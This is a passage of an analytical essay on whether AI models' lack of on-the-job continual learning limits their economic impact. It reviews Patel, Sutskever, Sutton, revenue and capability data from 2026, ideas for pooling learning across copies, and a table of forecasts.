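In the December essay, Patel goes further and argues that teaching models Excel now is pointless if they will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they won't. But a developer that expects a much better learner in two years can still make money from Excel skills in the meantime. Teaching a common skill once also costs less than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and other standard tools, but says people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company.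 The spending does suggest that developers don't expect models to learn everything on the job very soon, but it is weak evidence of what they expect in five years.

A commenter on the same essay proposes a more ambitious version of training beforehand. A large group of AI agents could notice from customers' complaints that they lacked some skill, build the practice environments themselves, train in them and release the result. Tens of thousands of copies collecting experience could make up for how inefficiently each one learns. The commenter accepts that this wouldn't work for winning a war, since nobody can send 1,000 copies to 1,000 different wars.

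#### Sutskever and Sutton

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel on Patel's podcast in November 2025. His own complaint was that models generalise much worse than people, who get good at programming after far less practice and carry more of what they learn over to other work. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* also reports his remark that models learn relatively little from reinforcement learning for the computation it uses.

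That would make it expensive to rely on ever more practice. If a developer spends equal amounts on reinforcement learning and pre-training, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total cost by 5.5, and a hundredfold increase by about 50. Patel cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the next improvement as large as a new GPT generation might take a million times as much reinforcement learning. Ord based this on a few published charts, so it is a rough guide at best.

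Richard Sutton has a different reason, which he and his co-founder Khurram Javed call the big world hypothesis. As Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises it, the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can hold only approximations and has to keep correcting them as its situation changes. Sutton therefore considers synthetic training data "a big mistake". He also believes that the ideas behind continual backpropagation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting.

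The hypothesis is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how often a model needs correcting and whether the corrections have to go into its weights. A tax assistant needs correcting when the law changes, and a new note can supply the correction. Sutton's argument is stronger for a robot in somebody's kitchen, which encounters small surprises all the time, many of them hard to describe in a note.

Sutton also objects to language models themselves. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel restates Sutton's argument that the models learn what people would say next rather than how the world works, and that they learn nothing from all the computation they use after release. Patel thinks these gaps are real, but he expects imitation to give a model a useful starting point for learning from experience. He compares human text to fossil fuels, which people needed on the way to something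 better. Sutton and Patel agree about what is missing but disagree about whether developers can add it to existing models.

### What 2026 did to the argument

Models improved a great deal in 2026 without learning on the job in Patel's sense. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Its estimate was 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025, and at least 16 hours, the most its tasks can reliably measure, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster writes that their mid-January prediction of the year's figure already looked clearly too low by early March.

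Programming changed the most. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent at most before February 2025. The figure is the company's own count, and people still directed much of the work.

Revenue is harder to reconcile with Patel's argument. In December 2025 he argued that AI companies earned so little because their models were nowhere near as capable as knowledge workers. He expected that by 2030 they would have made significant progress on continual learning and would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars. In August 2026, Reuters put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, citing a source, and *The Business Times* put OpenAI's above $40 billion. Their combined annualised revenue had thus passed $100 billion, near the bottom of his range, about four years early and with models whose weights mostly stayed frozen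 after release.

These facts refute any claim that frozen models would soon stop improving or remain a small business. They also show that Mowshowitz was at least partly right about how much value companies could get from models that don't learn on the job as employees do.

They don't refute Patel's claim about whole jobs. METR's tasks come with written instructions and don't depend on knowing a particular workplace, so they test the kind of work in which experience matters least. And $105 billion in revenue is only about 0.5% of $20 trillion, a low reading of Patel's figure for what the world's knowledge workers earn. That comparison understates how much work AI does, because AI is cheap. If AI costs a tenth as much as a person for the same work, that revenue pays for about 5% of the work, which still leaves most of it to people.

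AI has affected what firms produce much less than it has affected coding. In a study that MIT Sloan reported on in September 2026, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of large companies expanding their use of agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

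Patel would expect something like this, but so would people who disagree with him. A company that writes code three times as fast still has to decide what to build, test it and find customers. Better on-the-job learning might help with some of that, but these figures don't isolate its effect.

Patel dismisses the idea that firms are simply slow to adopt new technology. He cites Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants fit into an economy immediately, and says human-like AI would fit in even faster because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes. This is a good argument about human-like AI, but present models are very good at some parts of a job and poor at others. A company therefore has to reorganise before it gets much out of them, which takes time however capable the models are.

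He also admits that he has raised the standard he holds AI to. If someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. By 2030 he expects to be saying that AI has made a lot of progress on continual learning but still needs several other things. By his account, the lack of on-the-job learning is one of several bottlenecks, and he can't yet name the others.

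### What would follow if someone solved it

Patel's first essay makes a second claim, which could be true even if the bottleneck argument is wrong. Once models can learn on the job, copies working throughout the economy could pool what they learn. One AI would in effect be learning every job at once, and might soon become superhuman without any further improvement in its algorithms. Steinhardt's projection is the same, except that the copies learn from conversations instead of from doing employees' work.

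The two claims are in tension. According to Patel, the lack of on-the-job learning is a bottleneck because so much of a job is specific to one workplace. But what a copy learns about one lab's slides is of little use to a copy in another lab, so pooling lessons across the economy adds little if most of them are this specific. If most lessons are general, pooling is very valuable, but developers could also teach many of them through ordinary training, which makes the bottleneck less severe.

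Some lessons lie in between. A hundred copies in one company could all use what any of them learned about its customers, and copies in many companies might get better at settling into new ones. These gains could be large without making the copies superhuman at every job.

Enabling one copy to learn on the job wouldn't solve the problem of combining what a million copies learn. Patel notes in August 2026 that merging many users' separate weights into one model may be technically harder than updating a single user's, though he expects developers to manage it eventually. Developers would also need customers' permission. He suggests they might subsidise customers who share their sessions and withhold the best models from those who refuse.

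By December 2025 he expected gradual progress. Developers would release an early version, rivals would work out how it functioned and copy it, and human-level learning would take another five to ten years. He also expected diminishing returns to the number of copies. The first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a great deal, but the millionth would rarely see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. He guessed that learning might follow a power law:

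total learning = k × Nᵃ

Here N is the number of copies, k is a constant and a is a number below 1. For illustration, if a were 0.3, going from 1,000 copies to a million would increase total learning about eightfold instead of a thousandfold. The exponent a would surely differ between jobs. One reader objected that many jobs involve many rare situations, which a large number of copies would encounter sooner. This is clearly true of driving and may be less true of consulting.

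Greenblatt's reply to the first essay implies that pooling might not be necessary. He estimated that a human brain does perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, over 3,000 times as many. A model that learned as much as a person does from the same amount of computation could therefore become vastly superhuman in a single training run. The jump would be slower if human-like learning turned out to need far more computation for each lesson.

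In August 2026 Patel partly returned to his earlier view. He now thinks that a lead will be a bigger advantage once models learn from deployment, because the best model will attract the most work and learn the most from it. Customers would also find it hard to leave, since changing supplier would mean giving up an assistant with months of experience and starting again with a new one. In December he had doubted that there would be a runaway leader because rivals copy each other's breakthroughs, and because earlier advantages of this kind, such as having more chat users, had done little to reduce competition. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a rival can copy a method within months but not the experience that customers have already supplied.

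Large organisations would gain the most from having their own model weights. Patel calculates that a model like DeepSeek-V3 makes full use of its chips only when it generates more than about 2,400 sequences at once. A large company and its agents could run that many on a private version of the model, but one person with a private version might get less than a hundredth as much work from the same amount of computation.

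He also predicts that developers will release their best models sooner, because they would lose a month of experience for every month of delay. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for four months before releasing it in June 2026. So far the company has moved in the opposite direction, announcing on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This doesn't refute the prediction, because Anthropic's models don't yet learn much from deployment, so the company loses little experience by delaying.

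### The forecasts so far

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas and his colleague Trenton Bricken | 2025 | Reliable computer-use agents, able to do your taxes, by the end of 2026 | Patel still called progress slow in June |
| Patel | June 2025 | Even odds of AI doing a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028 | Open |
| Patel | June 2025 | Even odds of AI learning any white-collar job as well as a person by 2032 | Open |
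| Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario | June 2025 | Even odds of the same by the end of 2028 | Open |
| Patel | December 2025 | A product that its developer calls continual learning in 2026, human level 5 to 10 years later | First part doubtful |
| Douglas | Around the end of 2025 | A satisfying solution in 2026 | No public sign of one |

Mowshowitz said he would be inclined to bet against both of Patel's 2025 dates, because he expected the abilities to arrive sooner.

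Douglas's forecast has almost certainly failed, because no general-purpose model is publicly known to learn a job over months as an employee does. He could say that notes and long contexts have become good enough to count, and that's arguable for some coding work.

Patel's forecast for 2026 is harder to judge. In June OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's memory called Dreaming, which runs in the background and revises what the system remembers about a user. Turing Post classifies it as stored memory, not learning in the weights. Cursor does train on its users' sessions, but for one narrow product.

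Google has come closer in research. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a method that Google Research presented on 27 October. The model alternates between use and "sleep". During sleep, it stops taking input, moves what it recently learned from fast, temporary memory into newly added weights, and then practices on examples it generates. In tests, the model learned to translate into one unfamiliar language after another with almost no loss of the earlier ones. One of the tests used a model with 8 billion weights, and Google hasn't announced a product that uses the method.

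Researchers disagree about how much remains to be done. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has said the field is about three to five big papers away. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also suggests that learning in the weights may be closer than people assume, if recent methods work at larger scale. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told *Transformer* that people still have to supply models with neatly prepared data. A human-like learner would have to collect its own data and work out what problem it was trying to solve.

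Patel's date of 2032 is four years later than Kokotajlo's 2028 mainly because Kokotajlo expects AI to take over most of the work of AI research first, which would compress years of progress into months. Patel finds it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build that ability. *AI 2027* describes developers fine-tuning on real-world data every week and then every day, with more elegant methods arriving later in 2027, though Kokotajlo himself expected this to take somewhat longer.

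But an inventor doesn't need the ability the invention provides. AlphaZero's programmers, for example, couldn't have beaten it at Go. Research on learning algorithms also meets Patel's condition for fast progress, because a developer can run thousands of experiments in a data centre and score them automatically. It is hard to find a score worth improving, though, since a method that does well over 40 database questions may still fail over six months in an office. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, replied to Patel that limits like this one can hold until someone finds a trick, as happened with reasoning.

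Anthropic has begun to restrain the process that Kokotajlo relies on. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company won't use a new frontier model for research on future models for 14 days after training it. It has also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Both delays are short compared with the gap between 2028 and 2032, and they apply to only one company.
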